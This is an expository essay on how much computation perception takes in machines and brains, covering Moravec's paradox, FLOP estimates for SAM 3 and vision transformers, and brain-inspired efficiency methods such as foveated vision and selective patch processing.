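# The computing cost of perception in machines and people

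## What is being compared: felt effort, difficulty and computation

The computing cost of perception is the amount of calculation needed to turn light or sound into knowledge of what is there and where. People have little sense of this amount because their own perception feels effortless. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person because the schoolbook method takes a hundred single-digit products and then a long addition, but a computer needs one or a few operations. Outlining every cat in a photograph is the reverse. A person sees at a glance where the cats are, though tracing them takes longer. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name from Meta that outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase names. The program needs several trillion operations for a single photograph.

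Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced it to a shock in the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

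Moravec also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement. As an example of the gap in arithmetic, William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of π by hand and published them in 1873, with every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a program running on a new computer passed a billion digits. The perception figure deserves much less confidence than the arithmetic one, because it rests on an estimate that Moravec scaled up from the retina, while the arithmetic figure rests on things that can be counted.

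The computer scientist Narayanan quotes the 1988 passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and argues against it. Narayanan objects that nobody has ever drawn a fair sample of tasks and plotted their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers notice the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and ignore those that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That seems a sound objection to using the paradox as a forecasting rule, but a much weaker one to the narrower fact that some tasks feel effortless and take a great many operations. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing vision as an example after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012, and gives part of the credit to graphics processors, which supplied more computation. Object recognition programs became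 easier to build, but running them still took a great many operations.

### What "easy" can mean

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his work on stereo vision led him to the opposite conclusion, because the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that one job in real time. Settling such a dispute requires talking only about computing operations, and the word "easy" is confusing here because it can mean that a task takes little felt effort, that people differ little in how well they do it, or that it takes little computation.

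Psychologists can test felt effort indirectly by giving people a second demanding task at the same time, which should impair performance on the first task if that task takes effort. By this test, spotting an animal in a briefly shown photograph seems to take little effort. According to *Attention in natural scenes*, a concurrent task that demands attention barely impairs rapid scene recognition, and recordings of brain activity differ depending on whether the picture contains the target from about 120 milliseconds after it appears. Performance does drop when people must take in several images at once or a cluttered scene.

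Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, suggests that we often mistake variation between people for difficulty, because we judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo the median person. Chess therefore looks harder than seeing or walking, because chess players differ enormously in skill while nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well.

How a task feels, and how widely people differ at it, tell you very little about how much computation it takes. In the cat and multiplication examples, more effort goes with more variation and less computation, but other tasks don't fit this pattern. A person with absolute pitch names a note on the piano without trying, most people cannot do it at all, and a computer can find the frequency with a few hundred thousand operations. Adding up a column of two hundred single digits is tedious, but almost any adult can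 do it, and it takes only 199 additions. Judging the brightness of a million-pixel image is effortless for almost everyone, and a computer can do it with about one addition per pixel.

Part of the reason is that a task can feel hard because the brain is poorly suited to it. Moravec (2000) wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that in mental arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons built for seeing and moving struggle to process about one digit a second. Another part may be that people notice only a small part of what the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews estimates that put the total input to the senses near a billion bits per second and the output of behaviour near ten. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the lower figure fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information. On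 balance, their objection supports this explanation of felt effort, since it also implies that most of the brain's work goes unfelt.

### Counting operations

The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Many papers write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either the count or the rate, so readers have to check which one a figure means. Moravec uses an older rate, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction may do a piece of arithmetic or only fetch a number from memory, so MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, but 1,000 MIPS is roughly a billion operations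 per second.

None of these units covers everything a computer needs. Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of moving data in and out of it often limit a system's performance before arithmetic does.

Most of the relevant programs are neural networks, which multiply their input by stored numbers, called parameters, and add up the results, layer after layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) describes a forward pass of SAM 3. The main part of the network, with 439 million parameters, processes the photograph as 5,184 small patches. A text encoder converts the word "cat" into numbers, and further stages combine these with the processed photograph and draw the outlines. The model accepts one phrase per pass, so asking for the dogs as well requires another pass.

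If the model applies each parameter once to each patch, the image part alone takes 439 million parameters times 5,184 patches, or about 2.3 trillion multiplications, and as many additions. *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.81 trillion FLOP for the whole model on an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The two numbers are close, which suggests that the paper counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting them separately, as the definition requires, gives about 5.6 trillion FLOP. Such twofold discrepancies are common in the literature and mostly harmless, because the estimates for the brain are so rough.

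A much larger difference comes from the choice of task. *PicoSAM3* (2026) presents a tiny network that runs inside a camera sensor and outlines an object with 690 million operations, about 8,000 times fewer than SAM 3. But a person or another program must first draw a box around the object, so the network doesn't have to search the scene or recognize categories such as cats. A figure for the computation needed to outline an object therefore means little without knowing exactly what the program had to do and what information it was given.

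All of these refer to the computation used to perform a task once. Learning to perform the task usually takes far more. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. The same distinction applies to people, since an adult who recognises a cat in a tenth of a second has spent years looking at things. It is not useful to compare a machine's training with that tenth of a second, or a person's years of learning with the computation a machine uses to label one picture.

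### Where low-level perception stops

Low-level perception here means turning raw sensory input into edges, motion, shapes, objects and positions, before any deliberate reasoning about them. In hearing, it includes separating one voice from the noise of a room, but not working out whether the speaker is lying.

This definition has a fairly clear lower limit, but it is less clear where perception ends and reasoning begins. When someone reads a clock with hands, finding the two hands and their angles is perception. Turning the angles into "twenty to four" requires a convention that children learn at school and a little arithmetic, though a practised adult no longer notices either. Counting a stack of toy blocks in a picture also requires both perception and reasoning. A person can see some of the blocks but has to infer any hidden ones, because a block in the upper layer must have another underneath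 holding it up. If a machine fails at either task, the error may be in perception or in reasoning, and the wrong answer alone does not show which.

Carion and colleagues had to draw the same boundary when they built SAM 3, which accepts only simple noun phrases such as "striped cat". For requests that need reasoning, they connect it to a multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text. This model proposes simple phrases, checks the outlines SAM 3 returns, and tries again until they fit the request. Reasonable people can disagree about even simple phrases, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. Partly for this reason, the team collected annotations from three people for each phrase in its main test.

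### From the eye to the cortex

Human vision begins with the photoreceptors at the back of the eye: rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in daylight and let us see colour. Each eye has about 100 million photoreceptors, though the number varies between people. Published counts range from some 97 million in *Retinal Organoids and Retinal Prostheses* to more than 126 million in *The Role of RPGR and Its Interacting Proteins in Ciliopathies*.

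Their signals pass through intermediate layers of cells to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* gives 1.2 million of these fibres per eye, which works out at more than eighty receptors per fibre. At the centre of the fovea, the small spot of sharpest vision, about 35,000 cones have roughly one fibre each, while in the outer retina as many as 200 rods share one. This unevenness is why readers have to move their eyes along a line of print. It also makes the eye's output much less evenly sharp than a million-pixel photograph, although "a million pixels" is a common shorthand for it.

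The retina partly processes the image before sending signals up the optic nerve. According to Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, each fibre signals differences in light over space or time within its own patch of the image, so the retina as a whole delivers a million detections of edges and motion. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* estimates that a million ganglion cells together send roughly ten million bits per second, and cites an older table that gives hearing a hundredth of that rate.

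Most of the fibres lead to a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and from there the signals reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Cells in V1 respond to edges at particular angles in particular places. Later areas build on these responses. One stream runs through V2 and V4 towards the lower temporal lobe and processes shapes and objects, while another runs towards the parietal lobe and processes motion and position. Signals also flow backwards along both streams, so the order is only approximate.

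V1 makes up about 1.5 per cent of human grey matter, according to *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* puts all the visual areas together at 20 to 30 per cent of the cortex in humans and about half in macaques. Claims that half of the human cortex is for seeing appear to use the macaque figure. *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* cites 54 per cent of the macaque cortex for vision and only 3 per cent for hearing, but the first number covers every area involved in vision and the second only areas devoted exclusively to sound, so the true gap must be narrower. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, so anyone who scales up from the visual cortex to the whole brain has to decide how to account for them.

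The usual estimate is that people can recognise about ten images per second, but this is the least certain figure in the set. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes a classic experiment by Mary Potter in which people watched a stream of pictures and looked for a scene that had been described to them beforehand. They did better than chance even at 113 milliseconds per picture, or about nine pictures a second. Hagmann and Potter later found above-chance detection below 80 milliseconds, or more than twelve a second. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* reports that 44 milliseconds was enough for 50 per cent accuracy with simple line drawings. However, better than chance is a low bar, and detecting one expected scene is much easier than taking in everything in every picture. The eye also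 sends its signals continuously, not as separate images, so ten a second is a fair round number only for how often a person can recognise something new.

### Two ways to compare

A hardware-level comparison sets a machine's raw operations per second against an estimate of the brain's. Erdil, for example, estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, similar to one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A task-level comparison covers how well a machine and people perform the same task, and how much computation the machine uses. On Carion and colleagues' main test, which pairs photographs with short phrases, people scored 72.8 out of 100. SAM 3 scored 54.1, or 74 per cent of the human score, using the 5.6 trillion FLOP per image worked out above.

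Erdil estimates that one H100 chip has about the capacity of a brain. Yet SAM 3, which takes 30 milliseconds per image on the closely related H200, fell well short of people at finding and outlining what it was asked to find. Good outlines require the right program and training as well as enough operations, and a hardware comparison leaves out both the program and the training. A program may also work differently from the brain, so it may need far fewer or far more operations than the brain for the same task.

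## Why perception takes so much computation

SAM 3 uses about five million operations per pixel to process a photograph, whereas measuring the photograph's brightness takes one per pixel. Much of the difference comes from the task itself. A camera or an eye delivers a huge number of values, no single value is enough to identify what is in the scene, and the number of possible interpretations grows much faster than the number of pixels. The rest of the difference arises because current programs process a lot of detail that the brain never takes in.

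### A large input that never stops

A high-definition video camera records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels 30 times a second, or 62 million pixels (about 1.5 billion bits) per second. One eye takes in a similar amount. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a single cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the eye's 6 million cones about 1.6 billion. A microphone good enough for speech recognition delivers only about 16,000 numbers per second, nearly 4,000 times fewer than the number of pixels from the camera.

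A program with continuous input also has to process it as fast as it arrives. A program that sorts holiday pictures can take a minute on each one, but a car's program has to finish each video frame within 33 milliseconds or fall behind, and on a motorway the car travels about a metre in that time. At this frame rate, a method that uses a thousand operations per pixel needs 62 billion operations per second.

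Volume can't be the whole explanation, though. A phone compresses video of this size in real time without identifying anything in it.

### Ambiguous images

The bigger difficulty is that many different scenes can produce the same image. The brightness of a point depends on how much light falls on the surface and how much of that light the surface reflects. A white wall that reflects 80 per cent of the light in a dim corner produces the same pixel as a grey wall that reflects 40 per cent under twice as much light. A million pixels therefore give a million measurements for two million unknowns, not counting shape and distance. Distance is ambiguous too, because a toy car at one metre can cover the same pixels as a real one at 43 metres.

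Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Recovering a scene from an image is ill-posed mainly because many different scenes could produce the same image. The same is true of hearing. When two people talk at once, a microphone records only the sum of their sound waves. If the sum at some instant is 5, the voices may have contributed 2 and 3, or 9 and −4.

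People and machines both rely on assumptions to interpret ambiguous input: light usually comes from above, illumination changes gradually, cars have a typical size, and the overtones of one voice rise and fall together. Applying these assumptions takes computation because they connect distant parts of the input. Judging whether a patch is white requires an estimate of the light around it, and that estimate depends on what the neighbouring surfaces are.

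The possible interpretations of a line drawing multiply quickly as lines are added. In a drawing of flat-faced solids, each line can be a ridge, a groove, or the outline of a surface that hides something on its left or on its right. A drawing of a cube has nine lines, so there are 4<sup>9</sup>, or 262,144, ways to label it, and only a handful describe a possible solid. A few rules about corners quickly eliminate the rest, but no such shortcut seems to exist for arbitrary drawings. In *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), the computer scientist John Tsotsos lists this labelling problem among several in vision that are probably intractable, meaning that the time needed for the worst cases grows beyond any practical limit.

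More evidence can replace some of the assumptions, but processing it also takes computation. With two cameras, a program can work out distance, because near objects shift more than far ones between the two views. It first has to match points in one image to points in the other. If it compares a patch of 7 by 7 pixels around each of a million points with 100 candidates, it makes about 5 billion pixel comparisons per pair of images, or 150 billion per second at 30 pairs per second. Programmers can reduce this greatly by reusing sums from overlapping patches, but finding distance alone still takes a lot of computation.

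Recognition has the opposite problem, because one object can produce countless images. Suppose a program stores 3,600 pictures of a single cup, covering 10 sizes, 36 angles and 10 kinds of lighting. If each picture has 10,000 pixels and the program tries it at 10,000 positions, finding the cup takes 360 billion multiplications. Tilted or partly hidden cups would require more pictures, as would objects that change shape, such as cats. Neural networks avoid most of this work because their early layers detect edges and textures once, and their later layers combine these features for every category. ResNet-152 can therefore cover a thousand categories with 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per picture, far less than the stored pictures need for one cup.

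### Searching without a known target

In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989), Tsotsos proved that the worry about multiplying possibilities was justified for the task of deciding whether any part of an image matches a goal image closely enough. A "part" can be any set of pixels, including scattered ones, as when some of the stars in the sky form a hexagon. The program may test whether a set matches the goal, but may not use any knowledge of the goal to choose which sets to test.

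An image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, sets of pixels. A computer that tested 10<sup>18</sup> of them per second would need 40,000 years to test them all. Tsotsos proved that searching an image for a target is NP-complete in the size of the image if the program can't use its knowledge of the target. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If the program can use its knowledge of the target, the search time grows only linearly with the number of items on display, so twice as many items take twice as long.

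Knowing what shape to look for can greatly reduce the computation needed to find it. A thousand stars contain about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> groups of six. But a program designed to find regular hexagons can treat each pair of stars as one side and check each of the four remaining corners for a star. A hexagon can lie on either side of the pair, so the program needs about four million checks.

One proof of the NP-completeness result uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether a hiker can pack items with a certain total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the visual version, pixels replace the items. Each pixel adds to both the match with the goal and the mismatch, and the program must find a set of pixels with enough match and little enough mismatch. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as an image of this kind, so a fast method for the images would also solve the knapsack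 problem.

But the knapsack problem is only hard when the numbers can be enormous. If the mismatch at each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, a program can go through the pixels one at a time and keep a table of the best match for every possible total mismatch. For 100 pixels the total can't exceed 25,500, so filling the table takes about 2.5 million steps instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, pointed out that Tsotsos's problem has solutions that avoid exponential time because of the way the proof works. Kube was responding to a longer statement of the argument in *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (Tsotsos, 1990). Tsotsos accepts that these solutions are valid, but replies that they rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain and that their running times don't resemble human performance. This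 reply may support the argument as a claim about brains, but it doesn't show that the mathematics alone puts the task out of reach.

Even without Kube's objection, a worst-case result would apply only to the hardest images and to methods that must never fail. Interpreting ordinary photographs, or finding approximate answers, may be much easier. The result doesn't show how many operations a brain or a chip needs to find a cat. It is better evidence against a theory of vision, popular in the 1980s, in which a single general procedure works upwards from the pixels and handles every image. Tsotsos concludes that since people see without such delays, the brain must be solving a different and easier problem.

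Tsotsos starts with a brute-force search, in which the amount of computation grows as P<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>P</sup> × 2<sup>M</sup>, where P is the number of pixels and M the number of features, such as colours and textures. Considering only compact regions replaces the 2<sup>P</sup> possible sets of pixels with about P<sup>1.5</sup>, or 1,000 for the 10 by 10 image. The part that depends on pixels then grows as P<sup>3.5</sup>, so starting with a small, blurred copy of the image helps a great deal. Going from a million pixels to a thousand reduces P<sup>3.5</sup> from 10<sup>21</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Attending to one region at a time, and only to relevant features, reduces the computation further. The visual cortex has much of this structure, since its cells respond to small regions and its layers decrease in resolution. These restrictions make the search less general. A constellation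 or a flock of birds doesn't fit into a compact region, and if the first region is the wrong one, the search has to move on to another.

### The arithmetic of a vision transformer

Many current vision programs are vision transformers, a type of neural network that cuts an image into n patches and compares them with one another. The network represents each patch with d numbers. In every layer, it multiplies each patch's numbers by several tables of stored numbers, which together contain about 12d<sup>2</sup> entries. Each entry takes one multiplication and one addition per patch, so this part of the layer takes about 24nd<sup>2</sup> FLOP.

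The network also compares each patch with every patch, including itself, which makes n<sup>2</sup> pairs. Each comparison takes d multiplications and about d additions. Using the results to mix information from the patches takes the same number of operations again, so this part takes 4n<sup>2</sup>d operations. The total per layer is 24nd<sup>2</sup> + 4n<sup>2</sup>d.

ViT-B/16, a widely used medium-sized model, has 12 layers, a d of 768 and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14, or 196, patches. Processing each patch separately then costs 2.77 billion FLOP per layer, comparing patches costs 0.12 billion, and 12 layers come to 35 billion. Larger images are disproportionately expensive:

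| Image (pixels) | Patches | FLOP per image | FLOP per pixel | Share spent on comparing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 196 | 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.7 million | 4% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.3 million | 47% |
| 3,840 × 2,160 (4K) | 32,400 | 4.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 5.3 million | 88% |

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 21 times as many pixels as one of 224 by 224 but takes 38 times as much computation. Comparisons between patches account for half the computation once the number of patches (n) reaches six times the model's width (d). For this model, that is 4,608 patches, or slightly more than a million pixels.

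Engineers can avoid the steeper growth by comparing patches only within small windows, an approach that broadly follows Tsotsos's argument. With windows of 196 patches, the larger image takes about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, and computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, which still adds up. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest 900 by 1,600 pixel picture of a city street takes the same network more than 1,800 times as much computation as the 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits that researchers used decades ago. Networks have also grown by five or six orders of magnitude since then.

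Running ViT-B/16 on video of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 30 frames per second takes 39 trillion FLOP/s if the network handles each frame separately. If it instead compares all 122,880 patches from a second of video with one another, for example to follow movement, that second takes about 580 trillion FLOP, 15 times as much.

### Computers on board cars and robots

Self-driving cars have to process images from several cameras at once. According to NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*, the company's Hyperion platform has 14 high-definition cameras and two Thor computers, each with a peak rate of more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. These operations use 8-bit whole numbers and are simpler than floating-point operations (FLOP), and real programs rarely reach the peak rate.

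If each of the car's 14 cameras delivered 30 frames per second at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, ViT-B/16 would need about 550 trillion operations per second just to turn the images into descriptions of patches. That is more than a quarter of the two computers' combined peak. The car would still have to locate other vehicles, combine the camera data with data from nine radars and a lidar, predict what everyone will do and plan a route. SAM 3 would need about 2,400 trillion operations per second for the same 14 streams, more than the two computers can supply.

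The electric-car maker Rivian has designed its own chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip is rated at 1,600 trillion operations per second and that Rivian expects the computer built around it to process 5 billion pixels per second. At that rate, one chip could perform at most 320,000 operations per pixel. ViT-B/16 uses more than twice as many, even on small images, so Rivian must use a network that needs less computation, or else shrink or crop much of what the cameras record.

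NVIDIA sells a module for robots called Jetson Thor, which is about the size of a hand, accepts up to 20 cameras and has a peak rating of 2,070 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA names Boston Dynamics, 1X and Amazon Robotics among the companies that build on it. The rating is generous because it is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and includes operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. The memory supplies 273 billion bytes per second, so the module can reach its peak only if it uses each byte for thousands of operations.

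Specifications like these are evidence of what manufacturers consider worth paying for, but only loose evidence of how much computation perception requires. The same hardware also runs the planning software and, in robots, often a language model. NVIDIA says the car platform provides redundancy as well as performance, so some of its capacity is backup in case something breaks.

### The cost of tracing a line

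Different methods can need very different amounts of computation to do the same visual task. One example is contour tracing, which people use to follow a route on an underground map. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested it with a task called Pathfinder. Each picture, 150 by 150 pixels, contains two long dashed curves, several shorter ones as distractors, and two small circles. The network has to decide whether both circles lie on the same curve. There were three sets of pictures, with curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, and the networks were trained on 900,000 pictures from each set.

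Most of the networks were feedforward, so the image passed through their layers once. A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small area, so connecting the ends of a long curve takes many layers or very large filters. Networks with one processing layer could handle curves of 6 dashes but did no better than chance on longer ones. With three layers, most could also handle 9 dashes. With five, only the network with the largest filters came close to solving 14. The team then tried ResNets, the standard networks for recognising objects, with 18, 50 and 152 layers. Only the 152-layer network succeeded.

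Linsley and colleagues' own network was recurrent. It applied one main layer repeatedly, so activity could spread a little further along the curve at each step. It needed 4 steps for curves of 6 dashes, 6 steps for 9 dashes and 8 steps for 14 dashes. People also take longer when the two points are farther apart along a curve, which suggests the brain may do something similar.

The 152-layer ResNet had nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. Three other feedforward networks, designed to label every pixel, also solved the task, with 200 to 400 times as many. The number of parameters measures how much a network stores, not how much it computes, and a recurrent network uses the same parameters again at every step. The main filters in this one cover 15 by 15 pixels and connect 25 channels with 25 others, and each step applies them twice. If the layer works at the full resolution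 of the picture, each step takes about 13 billion FLOP and eight steps take about 100 billion. ResNet-152 takes 10 billion, so the recurrent network probably used about ten times as much computation.

Both use far more computation than a program written specifically for this task would need. A short program could find the dashes, link each one to the neighbour that best continues it, and follow the chain from one circle to see whether it reaches the other. This would probably take a few million operations at most, but the program would work only on pictures of dashed curves.

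Later researchers turned Pathfinder into a test of how well networks handle long sequences. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes versions in which the network receives the picture as a string of pixels, row by row. A 32-by-32-pixel picture becomes 1,024 steps, and a 128-by-128-pixel picture, used in a harder version called Path-X, becomes about 16,000. Vertically adjacent pixels in Path-X are 128 steps apart. A transformer that treats each pixel as a patch makes 256 times as many comparisons for Path-X as for the smaller picture, while a recurrent network takes 16 times as many steps. Large multimodal models have also had trouble with line tracing.

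### How the brain saves work

The brain has several ways of reducing the computation it needs for perception, and engineers have begun to copy them. The most obvious is limiting sharp vision to the fovea. Zheng and Meister call the impression of rich detail everywhere an illusion. Readers can test this by fixing their eyes on one letter and trying to name the letters on either side. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the primary visual cortex would have to be about a thousand times larger to give the whole visual field the resolution of the fovea.

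Chuang and colleagues built a robot that imitates this arrangement. It divides each image into 20 patches, small around the point of gaze and larger further out, instead of the 324 in a uniform grid of small patches. This cut the computation in its vision transformer by 94 per cent, from about 30 billion to 1.8 billion operations per image, counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation. The whole system became only about three times faster, because it also has to decide where to look and how to move.

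The gaze methods mostly performed about as well as the uniform grid. On six simulated tasks, with pretrained networks and no distracting objects, the better of the two gaze methods succeeded 74 per cent of the time on average, against 70 per cent for the uniform grid. On a real robot it did slightly worse, at 62 against 64 per cent for dropping a ball through a hoop and 18 against 24 per cent for inserting a toothbrush into a hole, though 50 attempts per task are too few to tell whether such differences are real. A uniform grid of 20 large patches needed almost as little computation as the gaze methods and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in simulation. Most of the saving therefore comes from using fewer patches, and placing them around the gaze recovers the lost accuracy.

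Sharp vision in one small spot would be of little use without eye movements. Wang and colleagues' program, AdaptiveNN, first looks at a reduced copy of the image, then chooses a region to examine closely and adds what it finds to a running summary. It repeats this until it predicts that another look would not help enough. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, an ordinary vision transformer reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with 15.5 billion operations per image. AdaptiveNN did about as well with 2.86 billion, 5.4 times fewer.

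The brain also reuses the same neurons each time the eyes turn to something new. AdaptiveNN similarly runs one network on each region in turn, so the amount of computation depends on how many regions it examines and hardly on the size of the scene. This saves the most computation when the relevant part of the scene is small. Wang and colleagues report a 28-fold reduction for recognising traffic signs in street scenes recorded from moving cars. The reduction would presumably be smaller for a task such as outlining every person in a crowd, where almost every region needs to be examined.

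Reuse also takes time, because the looks have to follow one another and neurons are slow. Tsotsos cites a 1982 calculation by Feldman and Ballard that complex behaviours take fewer than 100 successive neural steps. The brain can't reuse its neurons thousands of times while recognising a face, so it needs a great many working at once.

Most of those neurons are quiet at any given moment. According to Zheng and Meister, a neuron in the mammalian cortex fires only a few times per second on average, whereas strong stimuli can drive retinal ganglion cells to about 50 spikes per second. Since a synapse has little to do until a spike arrives, low activity saves work. It also saves energy, which is the main subject of *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary neural network carries out every multiplication, including those by zero.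 NVIDIA's chips can skip half of the stored numbers if programmers set two in every four to zero. The Jetson Thor datasheet of January 2026 assumes that this doubles the chip's speed, but that is a theoretical maximum, and programs usually gain less.

Finally, the brain discards most of its input. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, from a million fibres at 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike. The retina must therefore compress the 1.6 billion bits per second from the cones more than tenfold. Behaviour reflects only about ten bits per second. A typist copying 120 words per minute, for example, produces ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable. Expert Rubik's cube solvers absorb about 12 bits per second when they inspect a cube before solving it blindfolded. Estimates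 for recognising objects are higher, at 30 to 50 bits per second.

The brain has a lot to compute, even at 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Pressing the right key slightly harder adds nothing to the total, and neither does recognising a handwritten letter in a million nerve signals, although the typist couldn't choose the key without doing so. The brain can discard some information with little computation, such as a background that hasn't changed, but it can discard much of the rest only after working out what the input contains.

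*Attend Before Attention* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoGaze, a small network with 3 million parameters that reduces how much of a video a larger model has to process. For each frame, AutoGaze selects just enough patches to reconstruct the frame within a chosen error, leaving out whatever earlier frames already supplied. It uses large patches for plain areas and small ones for detail. A vision transformer with roughly 400 million parameters then processes only the selected patches. AutoGaze reduced the number of patches by a factor of 4 to 100, and about 1 per cent were enough for 4K video at 30 frames per second.

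The vision transformer ran up to 19 times faster, and the complete multimodal model up to 10 times. Both speedups are well short of a hundredfold, probably in part because selecting the patches also takes time. Combining this method with AdaptiveNN and the method used in Chuang and colleagues' robot would not multiply the savings, because all three largely remove the same unneeded patches. Shi and colleagues used much of the saved computation to process longer and sharper video. Their model's score on questions about fine details rose from 42.5 to 52.6 per cent when it processed up to a thousand frames at 4K resolution.

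## What evolution and childhood learning contribute to human perception

The fovea, eye movements and sparse firing evolved, and Moravec thought this history explains why engineers find perception so much harder to reproduce than reasoning. But a brain also changes a great deal after birth, so some abilities that seem inherited may come from years of visual experience. Engineers have to provide both the structure and the learning, first by designing a network and then by training it.

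### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

The argument has three premises:

1. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. The longer natural selection works on a skill, the more efficiently the brain performs it.
3. The more efficiently the brain performs a skill, the harder it is for engineers to match.

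If all three hold, perception should be harder to build than reasoning.

Fossil eyes show that perception is more than 500 million years old, but the age of reasoning is less certain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older knowledge about seeing and moving supports it. Narayanan accepts this but suspects that it undermines the argument. If reasoning depends on this older knowledge, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for engineers to build. The programs Moravec praised, such as the 1970s block-stacking planner STRIPS, worked only in small worlds with a complete set of rules. Language models have since learned to reason about a much wider range of subjects, mostly from text. This counts against Narayanan's suspicion, although the people who wrote the text could draw on their own experience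 of seeing and moving.

Abilities that have had longer to evolve are plausibly more efficient, but the link is loose. Reasoning has had little time to improve, since a hundred thousand years is only about 4,000 human generations. Erdil points out that even antibiotic resistance, which bacteria need to survive the drugs, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory. But extra time helps only if small changes can lead to a better design, and sometimes they can't, as the vertebrate eye shows. Its nerve fibres run in front of the receptors and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes have no such hole, but half a billion years of selection haven't removed it from vertebrate eyes.

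The third premise is the weakest. An engineer can match the brain's performance without matching its efficiency. If a program needs ten times as many operations as the brain to recognise a cat, a computer ten times as powerful makes up the difference. Graphics processors seem to have done this for object recognition, since Narayanan says researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s. Evolution may therefore better explain why perception takes machines so much computation than whether they can do it at all.

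### Erdil's amendments and forecast

Erdil thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's age isn't enough to make people good at it. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. At one bit per character, the rate used earlier for the typist, someone speaking 150 words per minute conveys about 12 bits per second, while a good home internet connection carries 100 million. Erdil argues that being good at communication brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. The comparison is a little unfair, because sending bits down a wire doesn't require understanding them. Still, it seems right that selection has to be strong as well as long, as it was for seeing and moving.

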